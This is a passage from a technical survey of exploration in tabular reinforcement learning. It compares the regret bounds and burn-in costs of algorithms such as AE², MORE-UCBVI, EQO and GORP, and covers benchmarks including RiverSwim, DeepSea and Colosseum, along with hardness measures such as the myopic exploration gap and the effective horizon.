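Wagenmaker and Foster measure this difficulty with the allocation-estimation coefficient, roughly the number of rounds that the best exploration strategy needs to distinguish the actual problem from those with different ideal visit counts. Their algorithm, AE² (allocation estimation via adaptive exploration), plays the decision that looks best whenever the data rule out the alternatives. Otherwise it mixes decisions based on its current estimate of the ideal visit counts with exploration that would reveal errors in that estimate. Its regret is at most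 $1+\varepsilon$ times the ideal, plus a burn-in term that depends mainly on the coefficient. For MDPs with finitely many states, a refined version has a burn-in term polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ and the inverse of the smallest policy gap, an exponential improvement on earlier work.

This result requires every transition to have probability at least $P_{\min} > 0$, so that any action can lead to any state. That excludes every deterministic problem, including the combination lock and the Atari tasks.

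They also prove that some burn-in is necessary. An instance-optimal learner can make only about $\log K$ suboptimal decisions, and it must do all the exploration needed to find the ideal visit counts within that number. In the example with a million informative arms, $\log K$ must therefore be of order a million. For MDPs, $\log K$ must be at least of order $SA/(\varepsilon\,\Gamma_{\min})^2$, up to factors that the theorem does not track. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a smallest policy gap of 0.5, on a scale where total reward is at most 1, this expression equals 320, which corresponds to about $10^{139}$ episodes. The lower bound applies to learners that also identify near-ideal visit counts. It is not known whether every learner with instance-optimal expected regret has to do that.

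AE² may incur linear regret until it finds the ideal visit counts. Wagenmaker and Foster leave open whether one algorithm can be instance-optimal in the long run and also achieve the worst-case $\sqrt K$ rate in shorter runs.

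## Constants, burn-in and tests on small problems

Instance-optimal algorithms may need impractically long runs before their guarantees apply. Algorithms with the best worst-case rate have the same weakness, because a rate omits constants and usually logarithms, and includes only the term that grows fastest with $K$. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the omitted parts can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rate.

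### An optimal algorithm that never starts learning

MORE-UCBVI is the algorithm from October 2026 with which Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithms from the worst-case rate. Earlier bonuses contain a logarithm of about $K/\delta$, which keeps the chance of any underestimate below $\delta$. For a bound on expected regret, $\delta$ has to be about $1/K$, so the logarithm grows with $K$ and ends up in the regret. The main part of the MORE-UCBVI bonus is instead

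$$\sqrt{\frac{64\,v}{n}\,\log\frac{HK}{SA\,n\,v}},$$

where $v$ is a deliberately high estimate of the variance of the next state's value, and the logarithm never goes below 1. It shrinks as the number of tries $n$ grows. Some estimates now fall below the true values, but the proof shows that the total loss from this is only of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

The bonus also has a second part, and the algorithm uses whichever is larger:

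$$\frac{4096\,H^2S\,\log(10HS^2AK^4)}{n}.$$

In the running example with 10,000 episodes, the logarithm is $\log 10^{20}$, or about 46, so this part is about 47 million divided by $n$. It exceeds 5, the largest possible value, until the learner has tried an action about 9.4 million times in the same state and step, but the learner can do so at most 10,000 times in this run.

Every estimate therefore stays at its cap, the number of remaining steps, beyond the 9.4 million tries. While the estimates for the next step are at their cap, an estimate can fall only when the bonus is below 1 minus the immediate reward, which takes at least 47 million tries. The logarithm also grows with $K$, so no estimate changes in any run of up to about 84 million episodes. In such runs, all actions look equally good, and the learner's behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always picks the first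 action, it never tries the second.

Zamir and colleagues remark that the constants could probably be much smaller. But even if the constant 4096 were replaced by 1, the second part of the bonus would be about 11,500 divided by $n$, and every estimate would stay at its cap for all 10,000 episodes.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which bounds expected regret by a constant times

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A(\log K)^2.$$

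With the constant set to 1, the second term is about 2.1 million after 10,000 episodes, although regret can be at most 50,000 by then. The first term exceeds the second only after about 100 billion episodes.

### Removing the burn-in

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* defines the burn-in cost of an algorithm as the number of episodes it needs before its bound matches the best rate. All the algorithms in the table have the leading term $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

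| Algorithm | Burn-in term | Burn-in cost in episodes | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP, original version | $S^2AH^2$ | $S^3AH$ | 10,000 |
| UCBMQ | $SAH^4$ | $SAH^5$ | 62,500 |
| UCBVI | $S^2AH^3$ | $S^3AH^3$ | 250,000 |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | $SAH^6$ | $SAH^9$ | 39 million |
| UCB-Advantage | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{33/4}K^{1/4}$ | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ |

Which algorithm needs fewer episodes depends on the size of the problem. With 1,000 states instead of 10, MVP needs 10 billion episodes and UCBMQ, a form of Q-learning, needs 6 million.

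MVP and UCBVI pay for the number of states because they estimate a full transition model, with about $S^2$ unknown probabilities for each action and step. Those estimates and the value estimates come from the same data, and earlier proofs could handle the resulting dependence only when the amount of data far exceeded $S^2$. The modified MVP comes with a proof that works with much less data, and its regret bound is of order

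$$\sqrt{H^3SAK\,\log^5(SAHK/\delta)}$$

for every $K\ge1$. Up to logarithms, then, burn-in is not an inherent cost of learning in the worst case. But the logarithm matters in practice. With $\delta=0.05$ it multiplies the rate by about 1,160 after 10,000 episodes. If the leading constant is 1, the bound is vacuous in the running example until about 2 billion episodes.

A bound from July 2026 makes the opposite trade. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* studies problems with unchanging rules and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, and asks whether the length of the episode has to appear in the bound at all. The best earlier rate was $\sqrt{SAK\log H}+S^2A\log H$. The new one is

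$$\sqrt{SAK}+S^8A^3,$$

with logarithms of $S$, $A$, $K$ and $1/\delta$ but none of $H$. Its leading term is the best rate for a contextual bandit, so for long enough runs, planning over many steps adds nothing to the worst case beyond logarithms.

With 10 states and 2 actions, $S^8A^3$ is 800 million. Since a learner can lose at most 1 per episode, the bound is vacuous for at least that many episodes, and for about 900 billion with logarithms included. Even without logarithms, the leading term overtakes the burn-in term only after about $3\times10^{16}$ episodes. The older bound's burn-in term is about 320 for five-step episodes. For episodes of a million steps, the new bound is smaller only after about $4\times10^{15}$ episodes. The result answers a theoretical question about what the worst case depends on, but it is not a reason to choose an algorithm.

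### EQO and its simpler bonus

When several algorithms share a leading term, the rate does not predict which will do best in a given run. Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, report that many algorithms with the best worst-case rate do worse in experiments than UCRL2, an older algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer with a worse rate. They attribute this to bonuses that guarantee optimism even in the worst case and therefore make the learner too cautious on ordinary problems.

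Their own algorithm, EQO (exploration via quasi-optimism), works like UCBVI but uses the bonus $c/n$, where $c$ is a single number. The reason for this form is a different way of writing the estimation error. Bernstein's inequality contains the square root of the variance divided by $n$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a related inequality bounds the error by

$$\frac{\lambda}{4H}\,\mathrm{Var}(V^*)+\frac{3H\ell}{\lambda n},$$

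where $\mathrm{Var}(V^*)$ is the variance of the next state's value and $\ell$ is a logarithm. The variance and the number of tries now appear in separate terms. EQO's bonus covers only the term with $n$, so the algorithm never has to estimate a variance.

Because the bonus ignores the variance term, the estimates can be too low. The shortfall adds up over an episode, but by the law of total variance the variances add up to at most about $H^2$. Lee and Oh prove that no estimate falls short of the true value by more than $1.5\lambda H$, a property they call quasi-optimism. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller bonus and a larger shortfall. Apart from a burn-in term, regret is at most

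$$4HK\lambda+\frac{88\,HSA\,\ell^2}{\lambda}.$$

Choosing $\lambda$ of order $\ell\sqrt{SA/K}$ balances the two terms and gives the best rate for problems with unchanging rules, $H\sqrt{SAK}$, up to logarithms.

The full theorem states its constants, so we can evaluate it:

$$38H\sqrt{SAK\,\ell_1\ell_2}+256\,HS^2A\,\ell_1'(1+\ell_2),$$

where $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1'$ are logarithms between 7 and 17 in the running example with 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$. The bound is then about 38 million, and it stays vacuous until about 26 million episodes. The algorithm itself is much less cautious than its guarantee. The theorem sets $c$ to about 377, so the bonus falls below 5 after 76 tries. With unchanging rules the learner pools its visits, and an average state-action pair gets 2,500 of them in 10,000 episodes. The bonus is then 0.15. In the refined UCBVI of Drago and colleagues, the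 correction for errors in the estimated variance is still 0.2 at that point, and it is only one part of the bonus.

### How EQO performed

Lee and Oh compared EQO with UCRL2, EULER, MVP, a version of UCBVI with variance-based bonuses, and ORLC, which tracks upper and lower bounds on the values. Their main test problem was RiverSwim, a chain with a large reward upstream at the right end and a tiny one at the left end. In the middle of the chain, an attempt to swim right succeeds 35% of the time and moves the learner left 5% of the time. With 40 states and 160 steps per episode, a learner that always swims right needs about 130 steps to reach the right end, so even a few wrong choices can make it miss the reward.

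The experiments used four problem sizes, from 10 states and 40 steps to 40 states and 160 steps, and ran each algorithm ten times for 100,000 episodes. Each algorithm's exploration bonus used the constants from its own theorem. EQO had the lowest regret. Only ORLC came close on the small versions, and only EQO learned the largest one. EQO took about as much computing time as MVP and UCBVI, and less than a third as much as UCRL2 on the largest version.

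The second test was the deterministic problem that Dann and colleagues used to study small gaps in bad regions. Over 500,000 episodes, EQO with its theoretical constant beat every algorithm except ORLC. A tuned EQO beat them all by a wide margin, although Lee and Oh acknowledge that comparing it with untuned algorithms may be unfair. They point out that ORLC is very hard to tune because its bonus has at least twenty terms, whereas EQO has one number to adjust.

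Lee and Oh made a fairer comparison on two larger problems, tabular versions of an Atari game and a grid puzzle, each with over 150 states. They tuned every algorithm on each problem by multiplying its whole bonus by an adjustable factor. They describe EQO's results there as consistently competitive, a weaker claim than the one they make for RiverSwim. This suggests that much of EQO's advantage on RiverSwim came from the size of its bonus rather than its shape.

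Prior knowledge also made a large difference. In the main RiverSwim test, the algorithms were given only that values lie between 0 and $H$. Lee and Oh repeated the test with the added information that no single reward exceeds 1, which lets the algorithms cap each estimate at the number of remaining steps and shrink the bonuses late in the episode. All the algorithms improved markedly, and EQO still did best. The lower caps remove a lot of unnecessary exploration without changing the rate.

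### Testing the measures of hardness

Instance-dependent bounds suggest another experiment, which is to compute the quantities in them and check whether they rise when a problem gets harder. Conserva and Rauber did this for three measures:

- the diameter, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another;
- the value norm, which is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value under the best policy;
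- the sum of the inverse gaps.

They distinguish visitation complexity, the difficulty of reaching all the states, from estimation complexity, the difficulty of finding a good policy from the data collected there.

They varied five families of small problems in four ways. In the first, the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. In the second, it sometimes ignored the action and left the learner where it was. The other two increased the number of states, one with some random actions and one without. For comparison, they took an algorithm that had done well in their benchmark and tuned it separately for each problem. On episodic problems this was PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning), which draws a problem at random from those that fit the data and follows the best policy for that problem for an episode.

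The table gives results for an empty grid in which the learner can move forward or turn. Conserva and Rauber rescaled each measure to lie between 0 and 1, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

| Quantity | More random or ignored actions | More states |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the tuned learner | Rises faster than linearly | Rises faster than linearly |
| Diameter | Rises faster than the regret | Rises about linearly |
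| Value norm | Falls | Rises less than linearly |
| Sum of inverse gaps | Rises slightly faster than linearly | Rises about linearly |

The diameter measures how hard it is to move around but doesn't account for a mistake losing less reward when actions have less effect, so it exaggerates the effect of random actions. The value norm moves in the wrong direction because, when the learner has less control, neighbouring states have more similar values and the variance falls, even though the rewarding states become harder to reach. Gaps shrink for the same reason, so their inverses grow, but more slowly than the difficulty of exploring. This pattern didn't hold in FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice, where movement is already so random that the sum of the inverse gaps hardly changed when the experimenters added more randomness.

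The value norm may look worse than it is because Conserva and Rauber divided the regret by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. That difference shrinks when actions matter less, so the regret in units of reward, which is what variance bounds concern, may have risen more slowly or even fallen.

They also make a more basic objection, that almost all value-based measures ignore noise in the rewards. Take a two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.2. If each arm always pays the same amount, a learner that knows this needs one pull of each. If the rewards are noisy, it needs about $\log K/0.04$ pulls of the worse arm over $K$ rounds, or about 230 when $K$ is 10,000. Both problems have the same gap and a value norm of zero. The objection doesn't apply to EULER's bound or the return-gap bound of Dann and colleagues, because the variance in those bounds includes the variance of the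 reward.

Conserva and Rauber propose a standard for future hardness measures. A measure is complete for a class of problems if, whenever it is higher for one problem than for another, a near-optimal learner also has higher regret on that problem, ignoring logarithmic factors. The definition also works with sample complexity in place of regret. They consider the gap-visitation complexity of Wagenmaker and colleagues a step toward such a measure, because it combines gaps with the probability of reaching a state. But it applies only to episodic policy identification, and there is no known efficient way to compute it.

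### The Colosseum benchmark

Conserva and Rauber also built a benchmark, Colosseum, with twenty problems in each of four settings, chosen to vary widely in diameter and value norm. Each setting is either episodic or continuing (the problem never restarts), and either ergodic (every policy keeps reaching every state) or communicating (for any two states, some policy can take the learner from one to the other).

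The five learners tested were UCRL2 and the episodic and continuing versions of both PSRL and optimistic Q-learning. Each ran 20 times per problem for 500,000 steps, with settings chosen by random search on other problems. A score of 0 means the learner played the best policy throughout, and 1 means it did as badly as the worst policy.

| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | not tested |
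| Episodic, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Continuing, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Continuing, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Optimistic Q-learning has a proven regret bound of order $\sqrt K$ in episodic problems, but it scored between 0.9 and 1 on most of the episodic grid worlds, so it had learned almost nothing in 500,000 steps. Scores also varied a lot between problems of the same type. For example, PSRL scored 0.00 on one episodic RiverSwim problem and 0.80 on another.

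The scores reflect computing time as well as learning speed. After ten minutes, the experimenters stopped the learning and the algorithm kept playing its latest policy. On many continuing problems PSRL ran out of time before 10,000 steps, so its poor scores there are weak evidence of how much data it needs.

On the continuing, ergodic problems, UCRL2's regret rose with both the diameter and the value norm. For PSRL and Q-learning, the value norm mattered more. Conserva and Rauber also tested four deep reinforcement learning algorithms on versions of the problems in which the learner sees a description of the state rather than its label. DQN, the best of them, was more sensitive to the diameter, and the other three were more sensitive to the value norm. A single measure of difficulty may therefore not suit every algorithm.

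### Stopping when the data are good enough

A practitioner could also use instance-dependent bounds to decide when to stop collecting data if the bounds did not depend on unknown gaps and variances. In *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022) replace these quantities with estimates from the data and prove that the resulting error bounds remain valid.

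They study problems that never restart, in which a reward $t$ steps in the future is weighted by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In each round, a simulator gives the learner a random reward and next state for every state, or for every state-action pair, so the learner has no need to explore. The simpler of their two tasks is policy evaluation, estimating the value $V$ of a fixed policy in every state.

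After $n$ rounds, the best achievable error is about $1/\sqrt n$ times the square root of the largest diagonal entry of the matrix

$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,(I-\gamma P)^{-\top}.$$

Here $P$ contains the policy's transition probabilities, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a one-step estimate of $V$, a sampled reward plus the discounted value of a sampled next state. The matrix $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ equals $I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$, so it carries the noise at each state back to all the states that lead there. Unlike the gaps and the value norm, $\Sigma$ includes the noise in the rewards.

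The simplest case is a single state that always leads back to itself. Its value is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so if the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the error after $n$ rounds is about $\sigma/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt n\big)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a target error of 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 rounds if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 250,000 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. A sample size fixed in advance would have to cover the noisier case.

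Their stopping rule, EmpIRE, works in epochs that roughly double in length:

1. A learning algorithm with the best instance-dependent error estimates the values from part of the data.
2. The rule uses the rest of the data to estimate the noise, and from it computes an upper limit on the error.
3. If the limit is below the target, the procedure stops. Otherwise it collects more data.

With high probability, the limit is correct in every epoch at once, so checking repeatedly does not invalidate the guarantee. The limit is also within a constant factor of the smallest possible error, so the rule doesn't stop much later than necessary. Khamaru and colleagues prove similar results for estimating the optimal values $Q^*$.

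The simulations of EmpIRE used a family of problems with adjustable difficulty. On the easier problems with discount factors close to 1, the worst-case theory required about a thousand times as many samples as EmpIRE used. Practitioners who stop when performance levels off may already use far fewer samples than the worst-case theory requires, but they have no guarantee that the answer is accurate. EmpIRE provides that guarantee if a simulator is available. A learner that has to travel to each state would also need a way to collect the samples.

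## Random exploration and the effective horizon

EmpIRE relies on a simulator, and most of the earlier learners explore with a bonus. PPO and DQN use neither. DQN trains a neural network to estimate $Q^*$ and explores with an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO keeps a probability for each action in each state, draws its actions from those probabilities, and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected.

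The regret proof for UCBVI fails for both algorithms because its first step requires that the learner's estimates are never too low. If DQN underestimates a good action early on, no bonus raises the estimate, and the learner returns to the action only by chance. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason why people use such algorithms anyway. With neural networks or other general function classes, the known algorithms with good worst-case guarantees require solving hard optimization problems or sampling from complicated distributions, while random exploration needs only ordinary regression.

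### One rewarded sequence

In the worst case, random exploration takes time exponential in the horizon $H$. This happens, for example, in a deterministic problem where each of the $A^H$ possible action sequences leads to its own final state and only one sequence, chosen at random, earns a reward of 1.

Until the learner finds the reward, every episode returns zero, so the order in which it tries sequences can't depend on where the reward is. After $n$ episodes it has tried at most $n$ sequences, and it can guess one more when it has to name a policy, so it is right with probability at most $(n+1)/A^H$. For an even chance it needs at least $A^H/2-1$ episodes. This holds on average over hiding places, so at least one hiding place requires that many episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this bound and show that trying half of the sequences in random order achieves it, in about $HA^H/2$ steps.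 For Freeway, with 3 actions and 50 steps, this worst case is more than $10^{25}$ steps.

The argument applies to every learner, including UCBVI. It is consistent with the bounds that are polynomial in $S$, because this problem has more than $A^H$ states. In the combination lock, which has few states, random play needs exponentially many episodes but an optimistic learner does not. DQN does no better than random play before the first reward, since its estimates contain no information about where the reward is.

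### Random play in DeepSea

DeepSea is a standard test of this weakness. The learner starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right. The large reward is in the bottom right corner. Reaching it takes $N-1$ consecutive moves to the right, so random play succeeds with probability $2^{-(N-1)}$ per episode.

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured how often random play finds the goal at all within 12,000 episodes. The experiment also included DQN and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The formula's predictions are very close to the counts for random play:

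| Depth $N$ | Predicted for random play | Random play | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.7% | 100 of 100 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 14 | 77% | 75 of 100 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| 16 | 31% | 32 of 100 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The deep RL agents found the goal no more reliably than random play. In the standard version of DeepSea, each move to the right gives a small negative reward, so an agent that hasn't found the goal learns to avoid the moves that lead to it. This may be why DQN did worse than random play at depth 14.

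Finding the goal once was also not enough. At depth 14, A2C found it in 12 of 15 runs, but its typical success rate at the end of training was zero.

An optimistic learner needs far fewer episodes here than random play. The deterministic version of R-max assumes that every untried action gives the maximum reward forever. Each episode then either collects as much reward as the best policy or tries a new action in some state, so the learner needs at most $SA$ episodes. At depth 16 the learner can reach 136 cells, so it needs at most 272 episodes, while random play takes about 33,000 on average to reach the goal once. At depth 30, the figures are 930 and 537 million.

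### Covering length

Random exploration nevertheless works on many problems, and several papers have tried to identify them. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) studied a learner that acts at random for a fixed time and then switches to the policy that looks best. They measured difficulty by the covering length $L$, the time random play needs to try every action in every state with probability one half. An earlier theorem had shown that Q-learning succeeds in time polynomial in $L$, so the remaining question was when $L$ is small.

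They consider problems that never restart. Let $\phi(s)$ be the fraction of time that random play spends in state $s$ in the long run. Let $\lambda$ be a number between 0 and 2, computed from the transition probabilities of random play, that is small if the states form regions with only narrow passages between them. The covering length is at most

$$8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\phi_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}}+1\right)\sum_s\frac{1}{\phi(s)}.$$

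The large bracket is a number of steps after which random play has reached any given state $s$ with probability at least $\phi(s)/2$, wherever it started. The learner has to reach $s$ about $A\ln(4SA)$ times to try every action there, and summing over the states gives the bound.

The bound is polynomial if every move has an equally likely reverse move. Random play then behaves like a random walk on an undirected graph, which visits every state fairly often. Most grid worlds have this property. Liu and Brunskill argue that the Atari game Pong has it approximately, if the state is only the angle of the incoming ball, and that this may explain why DQN learns Pong easily.

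A polynomial number of steps can still be large. For an empty $10\times10$ grid with four moves, the formula gives about 2 billion steps, but random play would typically cover the grid in a few thousand.

In other problems $L$ itself is exponential. Liu and Brunskill's example is a chain in which one action moves the learner a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. Random play reaches the end of an $n$-step chain only after about $2^n$ steps. The diameter is only $n$, because always moving right reaches the end in $n$ steps. They see the same structure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game on which DQN famously fails, where the player returns to the start after each death.

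For deterministic episodic problems, Laidlaw and colleagues count the covering length $L$ in episodes. A learner that has seen every state-action pair knows the whole problem and can solve it by planning, which gives a bound of $HL$ steps. This bound is vacuous or nearly vacuous whenever some state is hard to reach, even if the best policy never goes near it. $L$ also doesn't depend on the rewards, so adding a reward for every correct action would leave it unchanged while making the problem much easier for most learners.

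### The planning window

The effective planning window $W$, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, is the smallest number of steps a learner must look ahead to act optimally while ignoring all later rewards. It depends on the rewards. If each correct action is rewarded immediately and nothing else is rewarded, $W$ is 1. A learner can try all $A^W$ sequences of that length at each of the $H$ steps, so it needs at most $H^2A^W$ steps in total.

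The bound gets worse when rewards come late. If the same rewards arrive as a single sum at the end of the episode, $W$ rises from 1 to $H$, and the bound becomes as bad as the worst case. But the learner can still infer from that sum how many of its actions were right.

### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues start from the fact that an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner mostly stays close to its current policy $\pi$. To improve, it doesn't have to discover the best policy. It only needs some better policy $\pi'$ that its random deviations imitate often enough. Writing $w^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ takes $a$ in $s$ at step $h$, they define the myopic exploration gap, for finitely many states, as

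$$\alpha(\pi)=\sup_{\pi',\,c\ge1}\;\frac{V_1^{\pi'}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi}(s_1)}{\sqrt c}$$

subject to

$$w^{\pi'}_h(s,a)\le c\,w^{\mathrm{expl}}_h(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad w^{\pi}_h(s,a)\le c\,w^{\mathrm{expl}}_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all }h,s,a.$$

Here $w^{\mathrm{expl}}$ belongs to the policy the learner plays, including its random actions. The learner needs roughly $c$ episodes to get the data that one episode of $\pi'$ would give. Detecting an improvement of size $g$ takes the data from about $1/g^2$ episodes of $\pi'$, so the learner needs about $c/g^2=1/\alpha^2$ episodes in all.

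Their theorem makes this precise for a learner that refits its value estimates to all its data before each episode. If the total reward is at most 1 and every policy in some group has a gap of at least $\alpha$, the learner plays those policies in at most about $H^2SA/\alpha^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of possible value functions. On some problems, an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner needs at least order $S/\alpha^2$ episodes.

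With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner takes the action with the lower estimated value 5% of the time. Suppose the problem is deterministic and a change to the policy would raise the reward by 0.1. If the change affects one step, $c$ is about 20 and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 2,000. If the reward rises only when three actions change together, $c$ is about 8,000 and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 800,000. If ten actions must change together, $1/\alpha^2$ is about $10^{15}$.

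Dann and colleagues apply this to a grid in which the shortest path to the goal takes all 13 steps of the episode. With four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their formulas give the following:

| Rewards | $1/\alpha^2$ for the hardest policy to improve |
|---|---|
| Only at the goal | $3\times10^{21}$ |
| Also a small reward every 3 steps along the path | at most 43 million |
| Small rewards that lead away from the goal | $3\times10^{21}$ |

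In the last case the learner soon collects all the small rewards but then has to change its whole route to find the goal. Frequent rewards therefore help only if they lead towards the best policy.

The gap is also large when actions barely affect the next state, because random actions then do little to change which states the learner reaches. In a contextual bandit, the extreme case where actions don't affect the next state at all, $c$ is at most $A/\varepsilon$ for any episode length. A well-chosen $\varepsilon$ then gives regret that grows like $K^{2/3}$, while the worst-case guarantee for $\varepsilon$-greedy learning grows like $K^{(H+1)/(H+2)}$. For five-step episodes, a hundredfold increase in $K$ multiplies $K^{6/7}$ by 52 and $\sqrt K$ by 10.

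Laidlaw and colleagues object that the bound is often vacuous. In their counterexample, the best policy earns $H$ by always going left, and another policy earns $H-1$ by always going right. A learner that settles on the second policy would have to change every action to improve, so $1/\alpha^2$ is at least of order $A^H$. Yet the problem is easy, because a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward finds the best policy.

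This objection is weaker if a nearly optimal policy is good enough, because the second policy loses only a fraction $1/H$ of the reward and the theorem can leave out nearly optimal policies. It is stronger under the measure of sample complexity that Laidlaw and colleagues use, which counts only exactly optimal policies. Their other complaint, that nobody has an easy way to compute $\alpha$ for a given problem, holds in either case.

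In problems with finitely many states, $\alpha$ depends on rewards only through the total return of each policy. Potential-based reward shaping therefore can't change $\alpha$, because it adds rewards for progress that cancel out over the episode. Dann and colleagues conclude that when such shaping helps, it does so through the learner's initial value estimates, not through better $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration.

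### GORP

Instead of analysing DQN or PPO directly, Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a much simpler algorithm that also explores at random. GORP (greedy over random policy) works only on deterministic problems. It has two settings, the search depth $k$ and the number of trials $m$, and it chooses the plan one action at a time, starting from $i=1$:

1. For every possible sequence of $k$ actions, it plays $m$ episodes. In each one it takes the actions it has already fixed for steps 1 to $i-1$, then the sequence, then random actions until the end.
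2. It scores each sequence by the average reward from step $i$ onwards.
3. It fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest score as action $i$, forgets the rest of the sequence, and moves on to step $i+1$.

After $H$ rounds, GORP has a complete plan. Each round takes $A^km$ episodes of $H$ steps, so it uses $H^2A^km$ steps in total. With 2 actions, 5 steps per episode, $k=1$ and $m=20$, that is 200 episodes, or 1,000 steps.

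GORP is wasteful because it doesn't reuse data from earlier rounds or detect when two sequences lead to the same state. But its separate trials make it easy to analyse, since each score is an average of independent random returns, as in a bandit problem.

### When acting greedily on random play is optimal

Suppose that $k=1$ and $m$ is very large. GORP then takes the action with the highest $Q^1$, the expected reward when the learner takes the action and plays at random afterwards. For larger $k$, the scores approach values that come from applying the Bellman equation to $Q^1$:

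$$Q^{k+1}_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q^k_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that $a$ leads to. $Q^k(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the learner takes $a$, chooses the next $k-1$ actions as well as possible, and then plays at random.

A problem is $k$-QVI-solvable if every policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^k$ is optimal. (QVI stands for Q-value iteration, which means repeatedly applying the equation above.) Every problem is $H$-QVI-solvable, since $Q^H$ involves no random play and equals $Q^*$. With $k=1$, the learner can find an optimal policy just by measuring how well random play does after each action. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this is enough in about two thirds of the 155 benchmark problems they studied.

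They also give a problem that requires searching all $H$ steps. One sequence of $H$ actions gives a reward of 1 at the last step, while a wrong first action gives $3/4$ immediately. With 2 actions and 5 steps, the right first action has a value of $1/16$ under $Q^1$. This value doubles with each extra step of search, reaching $1/2$ under $Q^4$ and 1 under $Q^5$, so only $Q^5$ ranks the right first action above the wrong one.

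### The definition

For a given depth $k$, let $m_k$ be the smallest number of trials with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is

$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=\min_k H_k,\qquad H_k=k+\log_A m_k.$$

If no number of trials is enough at some depth, $H_k$ is infinite. Since $A^{k}m_k=A^{H_k}$, the sample complexity of GORP with its best settings is

$$H^2A^{H_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

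The logarithm converts the number of random trials into steps of search depth. With 3 actions, running 729 trials per sequence increases the amount of sampling as much as six more steps of exhaustive search would. Searching deeper can reduce the total sampling if it makes the right action easier to identify, because the learner then needs fewer trials per sequence.

The bound replaces $H$ with $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in the exponent of the worst-case bound. With 3 actions and 50 steps, an effective horizon of 10 lowers the bound by a factor of about $10^{19}$.

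### Bounding the number of trials

The definition doesn't say how to compute $m_k$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a problem is $k$-QVI-solvable and has no negative rewards, then

$$H_k\;\le\;k+\log_A\left(\max\frac{Q^k_h(s,a)\,V^*_h(s)}{\Delta^k_h(s)^2}\right)+\log_A\big(6\log(2HA^k)\big).$$

Here $\Delta^k_h(s)$ is the difference between the highest $Q^k$ in state $s$ and the highest among the actions that aren't tied for best. The maximum is over all steps, all actions and the states that optimal policies visit. Each part of the bound corresponds to a part of the proof:

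- $\Delta^2$ is in the denominator because telling apart two averages that differ by $\Delta$ takes a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, as in the two-armed bandit.
- $Q^kV^*$ limits the variance of a trial. As in the first-order regret bounds, the variance is at most the largest possible return, here $V^*$, times the mean, which is at most the highest $Q^k$.
- $\log(2HA^k)$ covers the number of comparisons. GORP compares up to $A^k$ sequences in each of $H$ rounds. If each comparison fails with probability at most $1/(2HA^k)$, the whole plan is right at least half the time.
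- The 6 comes from Bernstein's inequality.

If GORP's earlier choices were right, it never has to choose an action in a state off the optimal paths. Such states, however many there are, therefore affect the bound only through the average reward that random play collects in them.

### Two kinds of gap

The gap in this theorem, $\Delta^1$, measures how much worse an action is when the learner plays at random afterwards. It can be far larger or far smaller than the suboptimality gap of earlier sections, which is defined for a learner that plays perfectly afterwards.

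In the combination lock, every wrong action on the best path loses the whole reward, so its suboptimality gap is 1, the largest possible. But random play after the right first action almost never reaches the reward. With 2 actions and 50 steps, $\Delta^1$ at the first step is $2^{-49}$, so a learner that explores at random can't tell the two actions apart.

For the opposite case, suppose one action leads to a state where every continuation earns 1. The other leads to a state where one continuation in a thousand earns 0.99 and the rest earn nothing. The suboptimality gap is only 0.01, but $\Delta^1$ is about 0.999, so a few random trials are enough to choose correctly.

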